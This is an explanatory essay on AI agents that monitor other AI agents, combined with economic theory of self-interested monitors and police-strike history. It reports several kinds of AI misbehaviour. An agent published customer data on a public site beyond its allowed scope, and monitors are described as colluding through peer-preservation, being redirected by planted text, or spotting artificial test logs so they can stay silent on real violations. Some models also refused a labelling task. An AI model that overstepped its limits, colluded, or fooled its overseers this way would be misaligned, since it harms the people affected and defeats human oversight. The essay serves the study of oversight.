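# How oversight fails when AI agents monitor other AI agents and have goals of their own

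## What it means for AI agents to monitor other AI agents

An AI agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, usually to reach a goal that somebody has set. Most agents that companies now use combine a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with software that lets the model run commands, edit files or browse the web. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as working in a loop, in which it plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and plans again. Because the agent chooses its steps as it goes, nobody can check them all beforehand, so the checking has to happen during the work or after it.

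An AI agent's monitor is often another AI agent. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, says that one highly capable agent typically reviews another's actions and its written reasoning about them. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, a proposal from the testing firm Apollo Research, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) say that such monitors are now the main oversight of agents doing internal work at AI developers.

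An AI agent and the agent monitoring it form a small multi-agent system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines such a system as a network of two or more autonomous agents that make their own decisions, may hold information the others lack, and affect one another through messages or changes to a shared environment. The agents may pursue their own objectives or ones delegated to them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into miscoordination (agents with compatible aims get in each other's way), conflict (their aims clash) and collusion (they cooperate when they should not). A monitor that covers for the agent it checks is an example of collusion.

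A common point in this literature is that safe parts can add up to an unsafe whole. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, apply it even to a single organisation that controls every agent it runs. These surveys catalogue possible failures but contain little on how often they occur. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues deliberately anticipate threats that few people have yet observed, while Reid and colleagues mostly discuss unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones.

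### The worker, the monitor and the principal

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to find out why a monthly billing report is wrong and fix it. The agent edits some of the program's files, runs the tests and produces a corrected report. It tries to save the report to the company's internal drive, but the upload fails. So it publishes the report, including customers' names, on a public code-sharing site and tells the engineer that the job is done.

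A second agent reads the log, which contains the commands, their results and perhaps the first agent's written reasoning. It compares the log with the engineer's request and the company's rules, finds the publication and alerts someone on the security staff. That person takes the page down and decides whether the coding agent may continue.

The coding agent here is the *worker*, the agent whose actions are under review. The second agent is the *monitor*, whose job is to check workers and report or stop violations. A person can also be a monitor. The company is the *principal*, the person or organisation that the worker and monitor should both act for. A violation is any action that breaks the principal's rules or goes beyond what the principal allowed.

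The example is close to a real case. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company's AI agent, Claude, failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the action before it ran.

That check is the kind of monitoring that can block an action in advance. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its coding agent Codex, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Codex works inside a sandbox, a fenced-off part of the computer, and needs approval from a separate agent before it does anything outside. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which refused 7. Codex found a safer approach after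 four refusals, and stopped and asked a person after the other three.

OpenAI separates the worker from the reviewer because training has shaped the worker to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat a request for approval as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. But it sees only what reaches the boundary, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on it to catch a worker that hides its intentions.

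Offline monitoring means reading logs after the work ends. It cannot prevent the first harm, but the monitor can review a whole sequence of actions at once. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended offline monitoring to most internal use of its most advanced agents.

### Why AI does the checking

The most obvious reason to have AI agents monitor other AI agents is that there is too much for people to read. In September 2026, Anthropic searched its records for cases in which its models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search began with about 481 million transcripts, which a first scan for signs of internet access cut to 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those, which were still more than any staff could have read. The search found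 the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity. An earlier and much narrower search, also done by AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts that contained one of the four.

A single investigation can be too large for people as well. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined an attack by a swarm of agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). At an ordinary reading speed, a person would need about fifty hours to read one million tokens. METR gave much of the reading to AI, which was the only way to finish in reasonable time. It spent roughly $400,000 on this, so AI review is not always cheap.

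The constraint on blocking monitors is speed. If a person has to approve each command, the work waits for that person. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck) notes that human review becomes the bottleneck once an agent works for hours or several agents work in parallel. People respond by looking less closely. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, but the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits.

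Anthropic also compared human reviewers directly with its automated check. An outside vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they took to be a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests, while the automated check did equally well throughout. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. Engineers guarding a live system might do better, but they would have to do much better to match the automated check.

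Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that an agent that nearly always works correctly is harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its supervisor grows complacent. This is a reason to expect human attention to get worse as agents improve, which may shift still more of the checking to machines.

### What it means for a monitor to have its own goals

To say that a monitor has goals is to describe a pattern in its behaviour. Reid and colleagues use all such terms this way. When they say that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces output that would look like planning if it came from a person. Whether anything like human thought lies behind that output is a separate question. In the same sense, a monitor has a goal of its own when its output is biased towards some result other than the accurate reporting of violations. The monitor need not be conscious or have a long-held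 plan, and the bias might last for only one log.

A monitor's own goal can come from a competing task that the principal assigned. Companies want a monitor to stop dangerous actions without interrupting people unnecessarily, so OpenAI measures its reviewer on both the dangerous requests it refuses and the ordinary ones it approves. If a principal puts too much weight on avoiding interruptions, the monitor has a reason, in the behavioural sense, to let doubtful cases through.

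Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned good marks, and it can also leave a model with dispositions that appear in tasks the trainers did not have in mind. Hall and Thompson may have seen a harmless example when they asked several models to label logs of agents misbehaving. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused. Hall and Thompson suspect that a differently worded request would have worked, so the refusal was probably shallow, but it meant that their study could not use two capable monitors. A more troubling disposition is *peer-preservation*, in which an AI model, without being told to, acts to keep another model from being shut down.

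Finally, a monitor can pick up an aim from its context, the text it is reading. Much of that text comes from the worker, including the worker's account of what it is doing and why. METR's investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model they used as a reader, "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reviewing. Nobody had told it to adopt that perspective or, as far as anyone knows, trained it to do so.

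### Distracted, defecting and redirected monitors

In every failure in the billing example, the worker publishes the customers' names and no alarm goes out, but what happens inside the monitor can vary a good deal.

A *distracted* monitor misses the violation because its attention or capacity is taken up elsewhere. It may have several hundred logs to get through, or must also summarize each one for the engineers, while the single command that published the report sits among thousands of ordinary edits. This distraction need not resemble human tiredness. Anthropic's check performed steadily over long sessions, which suggests that a machine judging one action at a time does not wear down as people do, but finding one line in a very long log is a different task.

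A *defecting* monitor sees the violation but either does not act on it or helps the violator. It writes in its working notes that the publication breaks the rules, but tells the security staff that all is well. An instruction to keep the billing project on schedule or peer-preservation might cause this.

A monitor is *redirected* when something it has read, or the influence of other agents, changes its purpose or judgement. The worker writes in its log that the internal drive was down and that the public site is the usual fallback. The monitor accepts this explanation and passes the publication as legitimate. Unlike the defector, it reports its real assessment, but the explanation has changed that assessment. An outsider can cause the same failure by planting text where the monitor will read it. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands.

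All three differ from an inability to recognise the violation. A monitor with no other task, no competing aim and no misleading text to read will still miss the leak if it cannot tell that the site is public. Anthropic's automated check had a problem of this sort when Apollo Research tested it with artificial attacks. The main fix was to give the check more information about its surroundings, including which code repositories outsiders can see, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. More information would not help with a monitor that defects, because it has already recognised the violation.

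An experimenter can find out why a monitor stayed silent by changing one thing at a time. If the monitor flags the crucial command when it sees that command alone, it was distracted by other work. If it flags the command once the worker's explanation is removed, it was redirected by that explanation. If it does so once the competing goal is removed, it was defecting. A monitor that stays silent in every version probably lacks the ability to detect the problem. Records of real incidents seldom allow such comparisons. The distinction still matters in practice, and monika_j and Hobbhahn ask developers to show separately that their monitors can detect misconduct and that the monitors can be trusted.

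### Failures that coincide and failures that spread

Now suppose that the company adds a second monitor. Whether this helps depends on how the failures of the two are related.

*Independent* failures can coincide by chance, as when one monitor overlooks the crucial line and the other receives a damaged copy of the log. In a *common-cause failure*, supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason, as when both monitors run on the same model and that model mistakes the public site for an internal one. In a *cascade*, one failure makes the next more likely. For example, the first monitor passes the log as clean, and the second reads that verdict and only skims the log. The 2025 survey by Reid and colleagues describes similar problems as "monoculture collapse", the shared weaknesses of agents built on similar models, and "conformity bias", the tendency of agents to reinforce one another's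 errors.

How much a second monitor helps depends on whether it misses the same violations as the first. If each monitor misses 11% of violations, as Anthropic's check did in the comparison with human testers, both would miss about 1.2% if their errors were independent, but 11% if they had exactly the same blind spots.

Anthropic's figures show roughly how much the misses of two very different checkers overlap. The automated check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers stopped 6 of those. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, the testers would have stopped about 16, given how often they refused dangerous commands overall. Presumably, some commands look harmless to both people and machines. Two copies of one model have much more in common than a person and a model do, and developers often build their monitors from their own internal models.

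The first question is how often monitors fail and in which of these ways, but companies publish little about this. The research organisation GovAI, in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, could find information about offline monitoring from only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attacks, but not how many of the flagged attacks get past later filters to a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything its employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. Even good figures may soon be out of date. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

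How much protection a second or a tenth monitor adds depends on whether monitors fail together. The harm from a lapse in monitoring also depends on how the monitored agents respond to it. If they behave the same whether or not anyone is checking, the lapse only lets through violations that would have happened anyway. If they behave worse once monitoring lapses, they also commit new violations, which may overwhelm whatever monitoring remains.

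## Economic theory of monitors who serve their own interests

Economists studied monitors with interests of their own long before anyone built AI agents, mostly police officers, inspectors and company supervisors. They treat the worker and the monitor as players in a game, each doing what best serves its own interests given what the other is likely to do. These models show how a worker might respond when monitoring weakens, and what would make a monitor do its job.

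### Who guards the guards

The Roman poet Juvenal, writing about husbands who put their wives under guard, asked who would guard the guards. If nobody can trust the guards, they need guards of their own, and so on without end. The economist Leonid Hurwicz argued in his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), that the problem is less hopeless than it looks.

Hurwicz starts from the premise that rules do not enforce themselves. A player who would lose by switching to another legal move might still gain by cheating. Some people overlook this when they conclude that a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, needs no enforcement. They consider only the moves that the rules allow. Enforcement succeeds when cheating is less attractive than following the rules, both for the players and for the guards.

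Hurwicz suggests several ways to end the regress. Some enforcement needs no guard, such as spikes that slash the tires of drivers who leave a parking lot by the wrong exit. Some people, whom Hurwicz calls "intervenors", follow the rules out of conviction and have enough power or standing to make others follow them. Voters can remove officials who tolerate corruption. Officials also sometimes do the right thing for selfish reasons. In one agency, members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until judicial officials who wanted promotions set up a sting.

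Hurwicz also proposes a circle of three guards, in which each guard watches the next and one of them also looks after the treasure. This is probably the weakest of the suggestions. Strulovici (2021) points out in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* that the guards can collude, not least because each has some indirect control over the guard who watches it.

### The inspection game

The simplest model of a worker and a monitor is the inspection game. The worker decides whether to violate a rule while the monitor decides whether to check, and neither sees the other's choice in advance. Suppose the worker gains 1 from a violation if the monitor doesn't check and loses 4 if it does. The monitor loses 1 each time it checks and gains 10 if it catches a violation.

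| | Monitor checks | Monitor does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Worker violates | worker −4, monitor +9 | worker +1, monitor 0 |
| Worker complies | worker 0, monitor −1 | worker 0, monitor 0 |

In the only equilibrium, the monitor and the worker both choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options. If the monitor always checked, the worker would never break the rules, and the checks would be wasted. If the monitor then stopped checking, the worker would start to break the rules, and checking would be worthwhile again.

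Let *c* be the probability of a check. A violation earns the worker (1 − *c*) − 4*c* = 1 − 5*c* on average. Compliance earns 0, so the worker is indifferent when *c* is 20%. Let *v* be the probability of a violation. A check earns the monitor 10*v* − 1 on average, so the monitor is indifferent when *v* is 10%. In equilibrium, the monitor checks 20% of the time and the worker violates 10% of the time.

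If the penalty is harsher, so that a worker who violates during a check loses 9 instead of 4, a violation earns 1 − 10*c*, and the worker is indifferent when the monitor checks 10% of the time. The monitor's payoffs have not changed, so the violation rate is still 10%. The harsher penalty therefore halves the checking without preventing any violations, and the share of tasks with an uncaught violation rises from 8% to 9%.

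Tsebelis (1990) concluded in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* that, under a wide range of conditions, harsher penalties leave crime unchanged and reduce enforcement. To reduce crime, a government has to change what the police gain or lose by enforcing the law. In the example, doubling the monitor's reward to 20 cuts violations to 5%, and so does halving the cost of a check. The usual economic model of crime, which goes back to Gary Becker, predicts that harsher penalties deter criminals, but it treats the chance of detection as fixed. In the inspection game, the monitor adjusts that chance in response to the worker.

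Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that the result fails when the policy-maker moves before the potential violator. Suppose the principal can commit the monitor in advance to checking 21% of tasks and can make this known. The worker would then on average lose slightly by violating, so it complies. With the harsher penalty, checking 11% of tasks would be enough, so the principal gets the same compliance with about half the checking. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also argue that, even when both sides move at once, the result holds only for small changes in payoffs and only if the players choose from a few separate options. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, replied with two further models, one with several strategies and one in which each side is unsure about the other, and reached the original conclusion in both.

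The outcome also depends on whose interests the first mover serves. In *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, Andreozzi (2004) studied a version in which the inspector moves first, and found that a stronger incentive to enforce the law leads to more violations. The numbers above illustrate one way this could happen. A monitor that cares only about its reward for catches, and can announce its own checking rate, would choose just under 20%. The worker would then violate every time, and the monitor would earn about 1.8 per task. At 21% the worker would stop violating, so the monitor would catch nobody and only bear the cost of checking.

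People do not play this game quite as the theory predicts. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play it for money at the University of Leipzig. Half could steal from one another, and half could pay to inspect them. The punishment for a detected theft was 6 points in some rounds and 25 in others. In theory, the harsher punishment should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%. Both fell, and the effect on theft was stronger. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested Tsebelis's advice on 200 people by making inspection more rewarding. Thefts fell, as predicted, but inspections rose, although in theory they should not have changed.

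So people respond to their own incentives as well as the other side's. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because their strategic reasoning is limited. If so, AI agents that reason more strategically, or that developers train against one another for a long time, might come closer to the discouraging equilibrium than people do. None of these experiments involved AI agents, so this is only a conjecture.

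A principal may not know which situation it is in. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models delegated monitoring by an authority that sees how many offenders the monitor catches, but not how hard the monitor looked or how many offenders there were. A low number of catches could mean that there were few offenders or that the monitor made little effort. When several levels of effort would produce the same number of catches, the authority can get only the lowest of them from the monitor. But if the monitor itself strongly wants to stop offences, the authority can get only high levels of effort.

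### The price of silence

The monitor in the inspection game may be lazy, but it reports every violation it finds. A monitor that can hide violations can take bribes from the violators to stay silent.

In 1974 Gary Becker and George Stigler suggested two ways of paying enforcers to keep them honest. One is to make the job worth more than the enforcer's best alternative, so that dismissal is a loss. If a bribe is worth 50 and an enforcer who takes it has a 10% chance of dismissal, the job has to be worth at least 500 more than the alternative. The other is to pay for results, for example by giving enforcers the fines from the violators they catch.

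Both methods affect the worker only indirectly. Jing and Riyanto (2022), in *Crime and Corruption Deterrence*, treat the monitor's wage as the severity of its punishment for corruption, because it stands to lose that wage. A higher wage deters the monitor directly, but it deters the worker only by making an honest report more likely. They therefore expect a higher wage to have a weaker effect on the worker's crime than on the monitor's corruption.

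Jean Tirole's 1986 model has a hierarchy of a principal, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that would cost the worker money if the principal saw it. The supervisor can hide this evidence but cannot forge it, and the worker can pay for silence. To prevent such bribes, the principal must offer the supervisor more for reporting the evidence than the worker can offer for hiding it.

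Suppose the worker would lose 100 if the evidence came out, and so would pay up to 100 to keep it hidden. Bribes are awkward to deliver, and perhaps only half of their value gets through, since the worker may have to pay in favours rather than cash. The supervisor then receives at most 50, so a reward above 50 is enough to keep the supervisor honest. If bribes got through in full, the reward would have to exceed 100. Making secret payments harder therefore reduces the reward the principal must offer. A harsher penalty increases it, because a worker who stands to lose 200 can offer twice as much for silence.

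In the 1986 model, the difficulty arises because the supervisor dislikes uncertain income, which makes it expensive to offer a reward that depends on finding evidence. The fixed loss on each bribe belongs instead to a version that Tirole published in 1992. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) shows how the 1986 model can provide a foundation for the 1992 version.

The worker might also pay the supervisor beforehand not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model. It finds that the principal can ignore such deals if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Otherwise, rewarding the supervisor for its reports may not be enough, because a supervisor that never looks has nothing to report.

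A second supervisor could check the first, but this brings back Juvenal's regress, now with prices attached. Strulovici models a chain in which each monitor investigates the one before it and any two neighbours can strike a deal. Two requirements pull against each other:

- A monitor that finds wrongdoing must earn at least as much by reporting it as the accused would lose, or the two of them will gain by hiding it. This is Tirole's condition without any loss on the bribe.
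- The same reward tempts the monitor to make up an accusation without investigating. The expected punishment for a false accusation must therefore be at least as large as the reward.

Investigations do not always expose false accusations, so the punishment for a false accusation must be larger than the reward for an accusation. The next monitor in the chain must receive a reward at least as large as that punishment, and its own punishment must be larger still. If an investigation exposes a false accusation 80% of the time, a reward of 50 requires a punishment of at least 62.50, and the next monitor's reward must also be at least 62.50. Ten levels up, the minimum reward is about 466, even if every monitor investigates honestly.

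Strulovici proves that if rewards have any upper limit, no monitor in such a chain investigates and reports truthfully. The monitors near the end know that nobody will reliably check them, so they have no reason to be honest, and this removes the reason for honesty at each earlier level. The theorem assumes that monitors have no ethical motives and can always make deals with their neighbours, which is true of few real organisations. It still suggests that when monitors can collude, an organisation needs some people like Hurwicz's intervenors, because money alone will not be enough.

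### Planting violations to test the monitor

Roland Strausz showed in 1997 that a principal can do worse by checking an agent's work itself than by hiring a monitor. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010) summarizes his argument. Suppose that an employer promises a bonus for hard work and can find out how hard the worker tried only by making a costly check that nobody else sees. Once the work is over, the employer gains nothing by checking and may avoid paying the bonus by not checking. The worker foresees this and does not try. An employer that cannot credibly promise to check does better to hire a monitor, because the monitor does not pay the bonus and so saves nothing on it by skipping the check.

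Strausz assumes that the monitor's findings are hard evidence, which the monitor cannot misreport. Rahman (2012) drops this assumption and asks how to motivate a monitor when monitoring takes effort and only the monitor knows what it saw. Rahman's solution is for the principal to arrange some violations itself.

Rahman's example is a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob will report one every night without counting. If she pays the bonus for reporting no mismatch, he will always report that. If his pay does not depend on his report, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Now Bob has to count the money to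 know which answer will get him paid.

The same idea works when a worker might misbehave. The principal usually asks the worker to work but occasionally secretly tells it to shirk, and pays the monitor for correctly reporting which it did. Suppose that checking costs the monitor 1 and that the principal arranges shirking in 10% of tasks. In Rahman's scheme, the monitor gets about 1.11 for correctly reporting work and 10 for correctly reporting shirking. A monitor that checks earns 2 on average, or 1 after the cost of checking, which is the same as it would earn by always giving either answer without checking. Slightly larger payments make checking the better choice.

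If the principal plants fewer violations, it loses less work but must offer larger rewards. If it arranges shirking in only 1% of tasks, it must pay 100 for each correct report of shirking. Rahman notes that organisations already do something similar. American airport security staff superimpose images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens, and requesters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, include some images whose quality they already know.

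This also gives Rahman an answer to the regress. If a monitor's shortcut would change its reports in some situation, the principal can create that situation and make the shortcut unprofitable. If the shortcut would never change its reports, whatever the worker does, the monitor still catches everything it would have caught without the shortcut, so nobody needs to prevent the shortcut.

The assumptions are demanding. The principal must commit to the payments and be able to prove afterwards what it told the worker to do. It may need to make very large payments, and it can achieve less if payments are capped. Most importantly, the monitor must not learn about the secret instruction. If the worker reveals it, the monitor can collect its pay without looking. Rahman finds a version of the contract that discourages the worker from revealing the secret, but with only one worker, nothing can stop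 the monitor from buying it. Strulovici adds that the principal and the worker might collude.

### What carries over to AI monitors

These models belong to principal-agent theory, the study of what goes wrong when one party acts for another and knows more about its own conduct. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies this theory to AI, along with the common law on people who act for others. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user cannot easily see what the agent is doing, has given it wide discretion, and may not know whether it will stay loyal or hand parts of the job to other agents. Kolt thinks economic theory describes these problems well, but that its usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot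 interpret. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities visible and to settle who is liable for harm. An AI monitor is also an agent of this kind, so the same doubts apply to it.

Payment is the hardest remedy to apply to AI monitors. A bonus works on Bob because he wants money, but an AI monitor normally receives nothing for catching a violation. The nearest equivalent is training, which shapes a monitor's habits before it starts work instead of offering it something in exchange for a current report. Once the monitor is at work, promising it a reward affects its reports only if it behaves as though it wants that reward.

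A monitor that cares about the worker's survival, as in peer-preservation, needs no bribe to overlook violations. Suppose that the monitor in the inspection game loses 5 from each catch because of what happens to the worker. A catch is then worth only 5 to it, and the equilibrium rate of violations doubles from 10% to 20%. If the monitor's loss is more than 9, checking is never worthwhile and the worker can violate every time. In Tirole's model, the principal benefits because bribes are hard to deliver, but here there is no bribe to intercept or trace. The principal would have to offer a reward that outweighs the monitor's concern for the worker, without knowing how strong that concern is. No reward is large enough if the monitor will not trade the worker's survival for anything.

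Principals have some advantages over AI monitors that employers lack over human ones. They can write a checking rate into software, which makes it much easier to commit to one in advance, as in Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's objection. The pessimistic result of the inspection game therefore applies mainly where the monitor decides how closely to look. Developers can also try to train a monitor to report violations for the sake of reporting them, which amounts to building one of Hurwicz's intervenors instead of hoping to find one. How well this training works is an empirical question, as is the effect of pay on human auditors, which economists have tested in the field.

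Rahman's planted violations apply to AI monitors better than his payments do. A principal can insert a violation into a log without having any worker commit it, and can show the monitor the same log many times with small changes. Anthropic already tests its monitors with artificial attacks in roughly this way, though to measure them rather than to reward them. A monitor that protects workers should stay silent about planted violations too, so the principal can discover the problem and replace the monitor even if no payment would change its behaviour. But this works only if the monitor cannot tell planted violations from real ones. In Rahman's model there is no difference to notice, because the worker really does shirk. An artificial log may show signs of being artificial, and a monitor that recognised them could report every planted violation while staying silent about the real ones.

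## Historical cases in which police stopped enforcing the law

In the inspection game, a worker who is certain that nobody is checking always breaks the rule. Police strikes come close to testing this in real life, with the police as the monitors, the public as the workers and the government as the principal. When officers strike, they can leave an *enforcement vacuum*, a period in which the laws still apply but nobody enforces them.

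Economists value such strikes as natural experiments, events that change one thing for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied. Ordinary crime and staffing figures don't reliably show how police affect crime, because places with more crime tend to employ more police. Officers usually strike over pay, so if crime jumps when a strike begins, the strike is more likely to be the cause than the result. Some walkouts led to riots and killings within days, but others had no visible effect on crime.

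### Melbourne, 1923

Late on 31 October 1923, a squad of 29 constables at Melbourne's police headquarters refused to go on duty. Their new chief commissioner, Alexander Nicholson, had appointed four "special supervisors" to watch constables secretly on their beats. The supervisors were police themselves, and the constables called them "spooks". About half the city's force joined the strike, though detectives and senior officers stayed at work.

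The government in Melbourne answered Juvenal's question of who guards the guards in the obvious way, by setting other guards over its police. Many of the police then walked out together, and the government lost much of the monitoring it already had. In Strulovici's model of chains of monitors, a monitor may shirk or take bribes, but the monitors never walk out together.

The supervisors, nicknamed spooks, were probably the trigger for the Victorian police strike but only part of its cause. A force with fewer grievances might have put up with them. Victoria paid its police less than other Australian states did, and its government kept putting off a promised pension scheme. Constable William Brooks, who led the strike, had circulated a petition for better conditions two years earlier. In 1923 Brooks and 16 colleagues lost their places in the licensing squad without explanation.

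The riots did not start until Friday, two days into the strike, when crowds were in the city for the spring racing carnival. That night and the next, people smashed shop windows, looted the shops and overturned a tram. Three people died. Crowds also harassed the constables still directing traffic until the officers retreated to the Town Hall, then taunted them to come out. The strike caused a small cascade by making it harder for the remaining officers to do their jobs.

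Tram workers and sailors directed some of the traffic. The federal government refused to send troops against the rioters, so over the weekend the state swore in 5,000 volunteers as special constables, led by army veterans. The state discharged 634 strikers, about a third of the whole Victorian force, and took few of them back. Before the end of the year, it improved police pay and passed a law to provide the pensions.

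Later court records show that most of the people caught for the looting in Melbourne were young men and boys without criminal histories, although newspapers had blamed the city's criminals. The absence of police therefore seems to have led people who had previously kept the law to loot, but experienced thieves may have been better at getting away. News reports and court records cannot show how far crime rose above its usual level.

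### Boston, Montreal and Denmark

About three quarters of Boston's police went on strike in September 1919 over their right to join a union. *What happens when the police go on strike?* (Aziani, 2022) cites the historian Joseph Slater's account that petty crime grew into looting and violence over the first two days. The State Guard then took over the streets. Scholars have mostly studied the strike's effects on unions and labour law, and have done little to measure the violence.

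Montreal's police struck over pay on 7 October 1969 and stayed out for about sixteen hours. Robbers held up several banks, and looters broke into shops downtown. Taxi drivers, who had long resented a limousine company's privileges at the airport, attacked its garage, where gunfire killed a provincial police officer. The provincial police and the army restored order. The evidence is mostly news reports from the time.

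In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark dissolved the police force and arrested every officer they could catch. An improvised, unarmed watch corps replaced it for the remaining seven months or so of the occupation. The Norwegian legal scholar Johannes Andenaes later used the episode as evidence of deterrence. Robberies in Copenhagen rose from about ten a month in 1943 to more than a hundred, and heavier sentences for those who were caught did not bring the number down. Fraud and embezzlement hardly changed. Victims of these crimes usually know who did it once the crime is discovered, so the offender gains less from the absence of police.

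However, robbery in Copenhagen had already been rising during the war, and the last months of the occupation were not a normal time. Mancha (2022) warns in *When the State steps down* that older studies of police absence, including Andenaes's, lack a comparison to show whether crime would have risen anyway.

### Espírito Santo and other Brazilian strikes

The best measurements come from Brazil, where police strikes are illegal but fairly common. Each state has a Military Police, which patrols the streets and answers emergency calls, and a separate Civil Police, which investigates crimes. The Military Police went on strike 52 times between 1997 and 2017.

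*Greves policiais* (Bachett and Caruso, 2025) reconstructs the 22-day police strike in the state of Espírito Santo from news reports and interviews. On 3 February 2017, eight officers' wives blocked the gate of a police post to demand better pay. By the next day, relatives had blocked barracks across the state, and the officers stayed inside, saying they could not use force against their own families. This let them strike without admitting to it.

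Killings rose from about 6 a day to 8 on the Saturday, 17 on the Sunday and 43 on the Monday. Life in the richer districts went on much as before until the Monday, when looters raided shops in several cities, thieves took about 200 vehicles, and buses and schools shut down. Bachett and Caruso attribute the delay to the public's confidence that the police will come if somebody calls, which other scholars call the "idea of police". They argue that this confidence survived the first days of the strike and collapsed as news and videos of unpunished crimes spread.

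Federal troops began to arrive on the Monday. Over the next three days there were 17, 12 and 16 killings, still well above normal. It is hard to know how much the troops contributed to the fall, because by then most people were staying at home. The soldiers concentrated on wealthy and tourist districts. Elsewhere residents organised their own patrols, and in some neighbourhoods gangs or militias took charge. Private security firms did well, and according to interviewees some of their guards were serving military police officers. Residents also reported executions by a death squad, and some suspected that it had links to the strikers, which would mean that some officers were breaking the law as well as failing to enforce it.

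Official and union counts of the dead range from 210 to 224. If six killings a day was normal, 132 people would have died in those 22 days anyway, leaving about 80 to 90 extra deaths. But Bachett and Caruso also describe the 43 killings on the Monday as half a normal month's total, which would mean only about three a day and roughly 150 extra deaths. Cardoso and Resende (2018), in *Police and Crime*, put killings that February 64% above the previous year's figure, which favours the lower estimate. During the strike, the only figures came from the Civil Police union, whose members were threatening to strike too.

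Studies of many strikes give a better idea of what usually happens. Mancha examined 29 strikes between 2000 and 2019 by the Military Police, who patrol the streets, comparing daily killings in states with and without a strike. Killings rose by 45% during the strikes, which lasted eight days on average, and by about 65% on the second and third days. Killings had not been rising before the strikes. Deaths of pedestrians and cyclists in traffic accidents did not increase, so the rise was not simply part of a general increase in deaths. Mancha also looked at 194 strikes by the Civil Police, who work as detectives, and found no significant effect, which suggests that street patrols matter much more in the short run.

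Cardoso and Resende found a smaller rise in killings, 16%, for strikes between 2010 and 2014. They used monthly figures, which dilute the effect of a short strike. If killings rise by 45% for eight days and are normal for the other 22, the month's total rises by only 12%, so the two results are compatible. Their sample may exaggerate the typical effect because they included only strikes that caused enough disturbance to make the news or bring in federal forces.

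Two police strikes in north-eastern Brazil differed in size. Guerra (2023), in *Three Essays on The Economics of Crime Prevention*, estimates that the number of officers on the street fell by 70% to 90% in Ceará around New Year 2012, and by 33% to 50% in Bahia a few weeks later. Compared with neighbouring states, murders rose by 124% in Ceará and 78% in Bahia, and robberies by 202% and 44%. Thefts of parked vehicles did not change, but carjackings increased fivefold in Ceará and almost doubled in Bahia, so some offenders turned to more violent methods when they expected no police to interrupt them.

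Aziani studied a later strike in Ceará, in February 2020. The police associations claimed that 65% of officers had stopped work. Aziani estimates that police presence fell by about half, after accounting for the troops who replaced them. Killings were 110% to 250% higher than expected from earlier trends.

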